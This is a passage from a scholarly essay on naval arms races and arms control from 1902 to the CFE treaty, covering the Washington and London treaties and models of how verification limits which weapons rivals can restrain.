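Seligmann gives most credit to British building. Britain answered Tirpitz with more ships and with bigger, faster and better-armed ones, so Germany had to pay more for each ship to keep up. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships, not counting battlecruisers. *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann 2024) describes reports from the British naval attaché in Berlin that Britain's resolve had discredited the German supporters of a large navy after 1912. The attaché may have seen what London hoped to see,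 but Maurer supplies evidence from the German side. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz himself thought that building more battleships would only help Churchill stay ahead, though the Kaiser still wanted them.

Historians who play down the race argue that the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers and used the German fleet to get money from the Treasury. The jump from two ships to eight in 1909 is difficult to explain that way. Seligmann uses private letters and internal papers, which were not written for the public, to show that senior officers believed the reports about Germany.

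Better relations are the weakest explanation. Britain and Germany cooperated during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, but German naval building had already begun to fall, and neither side changed its naval policy as a result. The most convincing account combines the other explanations. Lack of money forced Germany to choose between its army and its navy, and the Russian threat favoured the army. Because Britain was also building, extra battleships would have gained Germany little.

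### Whether the race led to war

Germany had already reduced its naval effort when the crisis of July 1914 began, and Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war. The race therefore did not lead to the kind of war Fearon's model allows for, which begins because one side cannot bear the cost of racing.

He does think the race made war more likely in less direct ways. Defeat in the race made German leaders fear that their country was losing its place as a world power, which helped make them reckless in July 1914. In Britain, memories of the naval challenge influenced the decision to fight after Germany invaded Belgium and France. Churchill later wrote that the German shipyards had been "forging the coalition" that defeated Germany. Tirpitz disagreed. In *England and the German Fleet* (Tirpitz 1920), he called the Moroccan dispute of 1911 the only real crisis between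 the two countries in the decade before the war, and blamed the diplomats who had mishandled it. He had an obvious interest in clearing the fleet of blame. The race probably made Britain a more certain enemy of Germany but did not determine when or why a war would start, although one case is not enough to show whether arms races in general lead to war.

### Argentina, Chile and the Pactos de Mayo

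The race between Argentina and Chile grew out of a border dispute in Patagonia and the Andes. In the 1880s Chile had perhaps the strongest navy in the Americas, and in 1887 it approved money for a battleship, two cruisers and two smaller warships. Argentina ordered two battleships a year later. Both countries kept ordering warships through the 1890s. By early 1902 Argentina had two armoured cruisers under construction in Italy, and Chile had responded by ordering two battleships in Britain.

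Neither Argentina nor Chile could easily pay for their naval race. Argentina's debts had nearly ruined Barings, a London bank, in 1890, and Chile had abandoned the gold standard in 1898 during a war scare with Argentina. Both countries borrowed in London, and Britain bought grain and meat from Argentina and nitrates from Chile, so a war would have hurt British lenders and merchants whoever won. The British government offered to mediate, and both countries agreed.

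On 28 May 1902, Argentina and Chile signed the Pactos de Mayo (Pacts of May) in Santiago. Argentina renounced any intervention in Chile's affairs on the Pacific coast, and both countries accepted the British Crown as arbitrator of their disputes. Under the naval agreement, they gave up the warships they were building in Europe and agreed to disarm some ships already in service. For five years, neither could add to its fleet without giving the other eighteen months' notice. King Edward VII ruled on the Andean border that November.

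The agreement had advantages that Haldane and Churchill lacked. It settled the dispute between the two countries as well as limiting their navies. It was also easy to verify, because neither country could build a battleship at home, and foreign shipyards, bankers and newspapers would have noticed an order. In repeated-game terms, cheating would have been detected almost immediately. The notice period and the years needed to build a ship also gave the other side ample time to respond.

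After the treaty ended the arms race, the unfinished ships went to other navies. Britain bought the Chilean battleships, largely to keep Russia from getting them, and Japan bought the Argentine cruisers shortly before its war with Russia. Both cruisers fought at Tsushima in 1905, where Japan destroyed the main Russian fleet.

### Brazil's dreadnoughts

Brazil had not signed the naval pact between Argentina and Chile. In 1904 its legislature voted to fund a stronger navy, partly because those two countries had built up theirs. After HMS Dreadnought appeared, Brazil changed its plans and ordered three dreadnoughts from British yards. The first two joined the fleet in 1910 and were then among the most powerful ships in the world. Argentina and Chile ended their pact early, and each ordered two dreadnoughts.

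Argentina, Brazil and Chile each wanted bigger ships than their rivals had. The first Brazilian dreadnoughts displaced about 19,000 tons and cost roughly $8.9 million each. The Argentine and Chilean ships displaced about 28,000 tons. Brazil's third dreadnought, the Rio de Janeiro, would have cost an estimated $14.5 million, but income from rubber exports was falling, and in December 1913 Brazil sold the unfinished ship to the Ottoman Empire. Britain seized it in August 1914, and during the war it also bought the two battleships that its yards were building for Chile. Argentina received both of its ships, and Chile got one of its ships back after the war.

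Richardson's equations predict this kind of relapse when a third country joins a settled rivalry. The restraint of 1902 depended on both Argentina and Chile finding the race too expensive, and Brazil, with coffee and rubber money to spend, was not yet under the same financial pressure. The naval treaty of 1922 partly avoided this problem by including the five leading naval powers.

### What cost can restrain

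The price of a battleship rose while the Anglo-German race was at its fastest, which fits badly with the simplest version of the theory, that races slow as arming becomes more expensive. Tirpitz expected Britain to give up first. Churchill expected Germany to, and wrote in 1912 that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". When each side thinks the other is about to run out of money, high costs can be a reason to keep going.

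Cost eventually stopped Germany, which had less at stake than Britain in their naval race. In 1913–14 Britain spent more than twice as much on its navy as Germany did, and it had accepted a constitutional crisis to find the money. Britain imported most of its food, and losing a war at sea could have starved it. Germany could accept having the second-strongest navy in Europe, but it needed a strong army. Which side drops out of a race depends on how much each can afford and on what coming second would mean for it. If coming second had threatened both countries equally, the race might have lasted until one could no longer borrow.

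A side that drops out may keep competing in another way. Germany moved its effort from battleships to its army, where the rivalry with Russia and France was more dangerous. Its expensive battle fleet fought one major battle, at Jutland in 1916, and never broke British control of the North Sea. German submarines, which cost far less than battleships, sank enough merchant ships to endanger Britain's food supply.

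## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The First World War removed Germany from the naval race and left three of the winners competing with one another. The American Congress had approved sixteen capital ships, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Japan had just launched the Mutsu, then the world's largest battleship, and Britain had four giant ships under way to try to keep its position (Goldstein and Maurer, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994).

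Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, judged that these countries had few serious political disputes in the 1920s. They still worried about one another's building plans. Americans suspected that Britain and Japan, allies since 1902, might combine against them. Britain was deep in debt from the war, and in 1921 its economy shrank by 9.7 percent.

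### Hughes reads out a list of ships

In November 1921 President Warren Harding opened a conference in Washington. The other delegations expected speeches of welcome, but the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, presented a plan that named the ships each navy should scrap. The text appears in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

Hughes argued that governments could not regulate a building race while it continued, because "one program inevitably leads to another". Two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had only recommended that governments study the question. Hughes proposed that the navies immediately stop building capital ships for at least ten years.

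The United States offered to scrap fifteen unfinished capital ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, as well as its older battleships. Hughes asked Britain to give up its four new ships and nineteen older ones. Japan would abandon eight planned ships that it had not begun, seven that it had begun building or gathered materials for, and ten older ones. He also proposed ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the negotiators did not agree to any of these ceilings. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt commercial aircraft for naval use.

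### The terms

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923. The figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Country | Capital ships it could keep at first | Later ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
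|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. The building holiday ran for ten years from November 1921, except that Britain could build two new battleships, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could start replacing old ships in 1927. After the holiday, a navy could replace a capital ship only when the ship was twenty years old, but could begin building the replacement three years earlier.

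A navy had six months to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition and radio equipment, among other things, and eighteen months to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The five governments also promised not to transfer warships to foreign navies, so they could not pass surplus ships on to countries in another arms race, as Argentina and Chile had done. Each had to tell the others when it began building a replacement ship and what the ship's dimensions were.

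The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, or to improve existing ones. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but exempted Hawaii. The British zone began at 110 degrees east, which left out Singapore.

The treaty would last until the end of 1936. After that it would continue unless one of the five gave two years' notice, in which case it would end for all of them.

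### Why three rivals agreed

The ban on fortifications made Japan's lower ceiling acceptable. Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70 percent as strong as the American one, but Japan's limit of 315,000 tons was only 60 percent of the American limit of 525,000. Without bases on the way, however, an American fleet crossing the Pacific would arrive weaker. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted the ratio in return for the ban, and Japan kept the Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted scrapped. American codebreakers had read Japanese cables confirming what terms Japan would accept, according to the historian Roger Dingman (2010), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Britain and Japan also replaced their alliance with a looser agreement that included the United States and France.

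*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer 2023) attributes the bargain to both domestic pressure and fear of American resources. In the United States, Senator William Borah campaigned against naval spending and pushed Harding into calling the conference. British newspapers attacked warship building as waste, and Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed the chance to cut military spending. The British finance minister, Austen Chamberlain, thought the United States would outbuild Britain in any race, and Katō said of competing with the Americans that "we are simply not up to it". Harding privately told a journalist that the United States would race if patient talk failed.

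Maurer and Maurer conclude that arms control has historically depended on rivals' fear of American power, and they recommend an American military build-up as the best way to reach future agreements. Their evidence points at least as strongly to domestic pressure. Harding's threat was partly a bluff, because Congress was turning against naval spending. They argue, however, that a British or Japanese refusal would have helped him persuade Congress to change course. In the 1930s the American economy was still far larger than Japan's, but American potential alone did not keep Japan in the treaty system.

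In a negotiation among three countries, any two can threaten to settle without the third. Before 1922 Americans feared that Britain and Japan would combine against them. In 1930 the American delegation hinted that it would make a separate agreement with Britain if Japan refused its terms.

### What the navies gave up

Under the 1922 treaty, the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships by Maurer and Maurer's count. They did so on schedule and without inspections, since spies could check the limits on ships this large, as Coe and Vaynman point out. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the building holiday to 1936 and disposed of nine more ships, leaving Britain and the United States with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine. Britain's fleet of capital ships was then a third of its 1914 total.

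The treaties' effect on spending is harder to isolate. Dingman writes that historians generally agree the treaties reduced defence spending, but governments recovering from a war had other reasons to economise. Churchill, Britain's finance minister in 1927, thought that each country's finances were the real limit on its navy, and that treaties were useful but not necessary.

Hall's figures partly support Churchill. For much of the period Britain and the United States had fewer cruisers, destroyers and submarines than the London treaty allowed, and France and Italy did not use all of their capital ship tonnage, so those limits cannot have been what restrained them. However, the Washington limits on capital ships were well below what the three largest navies already had or were building, and those navies followed them closely.

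The treaties also helped opponents of spending, such as British Treasury officials, who could argue that there was no point in building up to a limit that the next conference might lower. Technical change slowed too. By Hall's account, a capital ship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, which was true of no other peacetime period of that length in the previous century. He attributes this to smaller budgets and fewer orders as well as to the limits on size.

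### Competition moves into cruisers

The Washington treaty capped the number of capital ships but did not limit the number of smaller warships. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun wider than 8 inches. Navies therefore built cruisers with 8-inch guns that displaced as close to 10,000 tons as possible. These "Washington cruisers" were the most powerful ships a navy could build without using up its capital ship allowance. Hall regards the type as almost entirely a product of the treaty, and thinks it was of little use in the next war, which had few of the gun battles these ships were designed for.

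Japan exceeded even this limit. It declared that its Nachi and Atago cruisers were within the 10,000 tons allowed, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Foreign navies could not measure the displacement of Japan's ships, though they could easily count them.

Carriers benefited as well. According to the U.S. Navy's history site, American battleship tonnage was close to its ceiling while carrier tonnage was almost unused, and each country could convert two capital ship hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, both of which Hughes had listed for scrapping, and both later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Hedley Bull later warned negotiators in the nuclear arms talks that the limits on big guns had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. The treaties probably accelerated this shift but did not start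 it, since submarines had already proved their worth during the First World War and aircraft were improving quickly.

In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva but failed to agree on limits for smaller warships. Britain insisted on having more cruisers than the others to protect its long sea routes. It quarrelled openly with the United States over the size and number of cruisers, a dispute Churchill dismissed as being about "silly little cruisers". Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted in 1922, and an American admiral threatened it with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth".

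### The London treaty of 1930

By 1930 the Depression had made it urgent to cut spending, and the leaders of all three countries wanted an agreement. The negotiators at London set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan was allowed 69.75 percent of American strength in these smaller ships overall, just short of the 70 percent its navy demanded, and equality in submarines. In the heavy cruisers that admirals on both sides thought decisive, it was allowed little more than 60 percent. As a compromise, however, the United States would not complete its last heavy cruiser until 1938, so Japan's actual share would reach 72.2 percent in 1935 and fall to the agreed level only after the next conference.

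Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the Japanese naval staff, led the opposition to the treaty in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overcame him only with the emperor's help, and Hamaguchi's government promised the navy more money in return for accepting the treaty. Six weeks after winning approval, Hamaguchi was shot, and he later died of his wounds. Over the next few years, Katō's allies pushed the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

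France and Italy stayed outside the new ceilings. Italy would accept almost any limit equal to France's, but France refused equality. Their rivalry affected Britain, which needed a fleet in the Mediterranean as well as one for the Pacific. The negotiators therefore included an "escalator" clause that let a signatory exceed its ceiling if a country outside the limits built too much. French submarine forces came to exceed British ones, but Britain never used the clause, because it feared destroying the balance with the United States and Japan.

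### Japan gives notice

On 29 December 1934, the Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, delivered Japan's notice to end the treaty in 1936, two days before the deadline for doing so. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other governments to give notice jointly, but none would. According to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, Saito told the press that Japan would scrap half its navy if the three countries adopted a "common maximum limit". The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, replied that the United States stood for equality of security rather than equality of armaments.

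Their dispute was about geography, since the United States had two oceans to guard and Britain had an empire to protect. Hall thinks the ratio and the ban on bases together had already made Japan superior in its own waters. Equal fleets would have increased that advantage, and Japan could have called them fair because the totals matched.

A second conference met in London in December 1935, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March. It kept the 35,000-ton limit but set no limit on total tonnage. It also lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, provided all the Washington powers joined. Japan and Italy had not signed by May (Davis, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Hall calls what remained "rules of gentlemanly conduct for the naval race that followed".

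### A real restraint or a recorded balance

One interpretation is that the treaties stopped a race that had already begun and kept it stopped for over a decade. Another is that they recorded a balance of power that lasted only while Japan accepted an inferior position. Which interpretation fits better depends on the pair of countries.

The first view is largely right about Britain and the United States. In 1929 both were close to a cruiser race that would have taken their fleets well above the later London limits, and Hall credits the 1930 treaty with averting it. He judges the limits on capital ships just as favourably, since a longer race would have cost Britain money it did not have and still ended in American superiority. The balance was already changing, and equal limits let Britain give up its naval supremacy at less expense and without a quarrel.

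The second view has more support in Japan's case. Hall finds that, after the initial cuts in capital ships, the limits had very little effect on Japan's operational strength. Japan kept its smaller ships at or near the treaty limits throughout, and it had more cruisers than the United States while the London treaty was in force. Its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many vessels due for completion in 1937, just after the treaties expired. From 1931, when Japan began its expansion in China, the limits restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan.

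The 1922 agreement still had substance, because Japan gave up a large building programme to get it. Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60 percent because he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan with less. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint could survive six rounds of hidden cheating when mutual restraint was worth 3 and mutual racing 1. If a country comes to value mutual racing at 2, restraint can survive only three rounds. If it values mutual racing at more than 3, the agreement fails even with perfect detection.

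According to Maurer and Maurer, Japanese naval leaders revised their estimate of the United States in the 1930s, arguing that its economic strength would matter little if its politicians would not pay for a large navy. Concern for status also weighed against the ratio, which had offended many Japanese officers from the start. Andrade's thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concludes more generally that the deeper the antagonism between countries, the less likely disarmament is to succeed. This is persuasive for the 1930s, but it can become circular if the failure of a treaty is the main evidence for the antagonism.

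American and British leaders did little to save the treaty system because they thought they would win a race. When the Japanese delegates left London, the Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval race!" The Japanese doubted that the Americans would build, and the Americans doubted that Japan could keep up. Tirpitz and Churchill had been similarly confident before 1914.

### Rebuilding, and whether the pause made it larger

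The United States began rebuilding before the treaties expired. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt assigned nearly a quarter of a billion dollars to new warships, and the next year Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. These programmes brought the fleet up to the treaty limits but not beyond them. Maurer and Maurer stress Roosevelt's restraint, which he maintained even after Japan left the 1936 conference, in the hope of bringing it back to negotiations. Japan meanwhile began the Yamato class, the largest and most heavily armed battleships in the world. In the late 1930s, with major wars under way in Asia and then Europe, Roosevelt ordered a fleet far larger than anything Japan could match.

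The building holiday made some of this surge unavoidable. By the end of 1936, 29 of the 39 capital ships that Britain, the United States and Japan still had in service were old enough that work on their replacements could start. Replacements that might have been spread over fifteen years now fell within a few. The holiday had also reduced Britain's capacity to build them. Some private shipyards closed, and one company, working closely with the Admiralty, gained a monopoly on naval guns and armour. Goldstein and Maurer blame the treaties for slowing British and American rearmament.

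But the building holiday cannot explain the size of the surge, because armies and air forces also expanded rapidly in the mid-1930s, although governments had failed to agree general limits on them. In the 1920s most leaders had also thought that cutting military spending would help their economies, but by 1936 they had seen government spending, including on warships, revive them. Delay also had some benefit, because a ship built in the late 1930s was worth more in battle than an ageing one built in the 1920s.

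Britain's separate 1935 naval agreement with Germany may even have kept one part of the rebuilding smaller. It set a target size for the German fleet that British planners knew and did not fear. Hall suggests that without the agreement, Britain might have overestimated the German programme, as it had in 1909, and diverted money to battleships from the aircraft it needed in 1940.

The main danger of the pause was that Japan and the United States resumed building at different speeds. Japan had prepared for the limits to expire and gained a head start. Once the American programme was under way, Japanese leaders could see that their lead would soon disappear, and they attacked in December 1941 while they still had it.

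## Why limits on some weapons can be checked and on others cannot

The governments that signed the 1922 naval treaty also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what checking each limit would have required. They argue that rivals often refuse arms control even when they see its benefit, because inspections that expose cheating may also expose military secrets. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

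### Why a state keeps a promise not to arm

In the model, one state could arm, and a second could respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. In each round the second state offers the first a share of what they dispute. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses in secret whether to pay for a weapons programme. Each round of work has some chance of producing the weapon. Once the weapon exists, everyone knows about it, and it permanently strengthens its owner's bargaining position.

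Until then the second state has to look for the programme. It can use unilateral monitoring, such as spies, satellites and the press, or ask for cooperative monitoring, such as inspections and declarations, which needs the rival's help.

In a deal, the first state does not arm and the second rewards it with a better share. If the second state discovers a programme, the reward stops and the two return to racing or fighting. Without inspections, such a deal is possible only if

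δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves by sparing both states a race, and it is the most the second state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught it cheating. A round of work costs k, and δ discounts the next round, as in the repeated game.

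The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by what the cheater would then lose. Successfully building a new weapon counts as discovery, because that also ends the deal. The right side is the expected gain from arming in secret, minus its cost.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A race would leave the first state with 30 and the second with 50, and waste the other 20. A finished weapon would raise the first state's 30 to 80. If a round of secret work costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the deal holds when the second state has at least a 31 percent chance of detecting the work in each round. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 56 percent. If the chance of success stays at 20 percent but the weapon raises the first state's share to 90, the required chance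 of detection is 43 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would give it a large advantage, therefore need closer monitoring.

### When inspections give too much away

A deal with inspections has to meet a second condition, because what the inspectors learn may help their own side in a war or an arms race. The inspecting state must do at least as well under the deal as it could by exploiting what its inspectors saw, and the inspected state must do at least as well as it could by expelling them and arming openly.

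In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming is worth about 39 to the first state, so a deal can give the second at most about 61 of the 100. The second state would get 50 from a race if it had inspected nothing. If its inspectors learned enough to raise that 50 above 61, no deal could satisfy both states, however reliably the inspections caught cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether the rival was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state that sees cheating at once is no worse off than it would be without a deal. This differs from the earlier result that restraint fails when a lead could be decisive, because Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is short and that little arming happens within it. A state that could finish a decisive weapon between two inspections would still have a strong reason to cheat.

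Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that monitors never accuse an innocent state. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the pattern, though a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain.

How much inspections reveal depends on the weapon and on the country. Small weapons that many sites can produce, or that resemble civilian goods, need more intrusive searches. Inspections are riskier for a secretive government that makes the weapon on military bases than for a country with a free press and privately owned factories. In the extended version of Coe and Vaynman's model, where both states can arm, there is no deal if inspections are too risky for even one of them.

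### Ships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure their guns, because it thought neither could be in real doubt. It also expected to hear of any new battleship from some source before long. American and French officials agreed that large warships were hard to hide, and each one took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, such as those of Japan's heavy cruisers, but the Admiralty did not expect them to miss large ones.

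Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up men it had already trained, and in 1921 British officials observed that France could draft skilled mechanics into its air force from every trade. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to military ones. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian production ended and military production began.

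Inspectors could have checked limits on land or air forces. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German forces after the First World War, and Allied officials supervised compliance in Germany. Even France, which was inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the system had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

British ministers feared that inspections would show the French that Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty of 1925, to help France if Germany attacked, was worthless. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which Britain could accept only because other countries did not know. The following year the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

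These records are strong evidence that secrecy blocked a deal, but they fit the model only loosely. In the model, the inspecting side is tempted to attack or race harder, whereas the British mainly feared losing the confidence of a friendly country. One American worry, that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines, fits better.

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91 is a closer match. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search presidential palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had the weapons, and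 the United States invaded in 2003.

### Two measures of dual-use technology

Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why rivals limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two measures instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how similar its civilian and military development are, where and how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert one version into the other. When the two versions look alike, states need more information to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, and inspecting them exposes more secrets because the same equipment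 or factory also serves purposes outside the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies. Five of them changed character over time and count twice, which gives 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | Ships, aircraft, artillery, drones before 2006 | Agreements on all, three of them imposed on defeated countries |
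| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on three, two of them with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification |

Some researchers use the term "dead zone" for technologies on which rivals can check a limit only through intrusive inspections that would also reveal too much. Warships fall outside it. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a merchant ship, so intelligence services could check compliance with the naval treaties without entering the shipyards, where inspectors might have learned about other vessels. Drones moved into the dead zone as cheap commercial models spread and came to resemble military ones.

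Satellites also moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s both countries were developing spacecraft that could dock with a satellite, and a craft able to repair a satellite could also disable it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections of space systems could disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

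Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same researchers scored the technologies and judged how well the episodes supported the theory. Two of their classifications are also questionable.

Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have the same scores. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe still place biological technology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. That placement matches the outcome better than the scores do, since the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty has none.

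They also rate civilian and military aeroplanes as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. But interwar officials could not separate civilian from military aviation, which is Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why limits on aircraft failed. If interwar aeroplanes had their own entry, as early satellites do, they would probably fall in the dead zone. That would support the theory, but it also shows how much the results depend on where the researchers divide the periods.

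Vaynman and Volpe also expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of what they own. The effects of an attack are easier to see than a hidden weapon, but other states can respond only after the damage is done.

### Counting tanks in Europe

Tanks are easy to recognise but also numerous, mobile and small enough to hide. Governments limited them across a continent only once they had found a way to inspect without seeing everything. Earlier talks between the US-led NATO alliance and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had considered a limit of 700,000 ground troops on each side but, according to NTI, an American security organisation, ended without a treaty.

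In November 1990, 22 countries from the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, known as the CFE treaty. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and gave each alliance the same ceilings, which appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993):

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
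- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

The two alliances had 40 months to reach these levels. Lower ceilings for zones within Europe kept either side from massing its whole allowance near the front line.

The inspection rules show how negotiators can reduce the transparency–security trade-off. An inspecting country gave 36 hours' notice before its team arrived but named the first base only after the team had landed. The host then had to take the inspectors there, normally within nine hours. It could not refuse inspection of a declared base, and the short warning made it harder to hide tanks.

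Inspectors could examine weapons only closely enough to confirm their number and type. The host could cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of buildings with no door wider than two metres, which protected offices and laboratories but not tank sheds. It could also close off a few sensitive points, but it then had to declare whether they contained any weapons covered by the limits and satisfy the inspectors about the number. A country could refuse access to an area outside its declared bases, but according to FAS's *Inspections and Verification* it then had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained none of these weapons.

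Treaty countries had removed more than 58,000 weapons by May 1996, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. NATO later put the number destroyed since 1992 at over 100,000, checked by almost 6,000 inspections. Between July 1992 and November 1995, Russia's holdings in the treaty area fell from 42,692 weapons to 25,356. Germany's holdings, enlarged by its absorption of the East German army, fell from 22,300 to 8,599.

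The treaty did not cause all of this. According to the FAS history, the United States moved many of its weapons out of Europe to fight the Gulf War, and Russia was cutting its forces for economic and political reasons. The treaty's separate effect is easier to see by comparison with the area east of the Urals, which was outside the treaty area and not inspected. The Soviet Union had also promised to reduce equipment there, but FAS records little progress up to 1995, while the inspected reductions went ahead. Russia was short of money for both, but it spent what it had mainly on the reductions that others could check.

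The treaty ended over a political dispute. Its ceilings applied to two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its former members later joined NATO. The signatories agreed on a revised version in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, which ended inspections of its forces. It formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

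### Does politics matter more than verification?

Many scholars of arms control think that domestic politics and relations between rivals decide whether a deal happens, and that arguments about inspections are often a pretext. The CFE treaty seems to support this view. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says that the treaty mainly cut Soviet forces and hardly affected NATO's, which would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

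Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over arms control are largely about cheating. They argue that suspicious politicians would drop their objections if inspections were sure to catch cheating, but governments do not accept such inspections because the inspections would reveal secrets. They add that politicians who want military superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply through a deal.

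This reply works only if both sides roughly agree about who would win a race. In the model, everyone knows what a race or a war would bring. In 1936 American and Japanese leaders each expected to win, and no division of ships could have given each side what it thought it could get by building.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that rivals will agree to a limit without inspections if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough, given the temptation to cheat. The years before 1914 are evidence against this. Battleships were about as easy to count in 1912 as in 1922, except when contracts were placed early, as in the 1909 scare. But Germany refused Churchill's naval holiday mostly for reasons other than monitoring.

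The evidence for their theory is stronger when it compares different weapons under the same politics. Between the wars, the same governments in the same years limited battleships but not aircraft. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling over verification. Hostility between governments cannot explain why they limited one weapon but not the other.

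Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that rivals have reached agreements in good times and bad, including one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. But they also describe how politics can affect verification. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that openness would weaken their authority at home as well as help the American military. In the mid-1980s they decided that they needed less secrecy, which weakened their objections to intrusive inspections and helped make the trade-off less severe.

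Which weapons rivals can limit therefore depends more on verification than on politics, but politics matters more for when they try and how long the limits last. Japan gave up the naval treaties although navies could still count each other's battleships, and Russia stopped admitting CFE inspectors after the system had worked for fifteen years.

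## Fear of reprisal and bans on use

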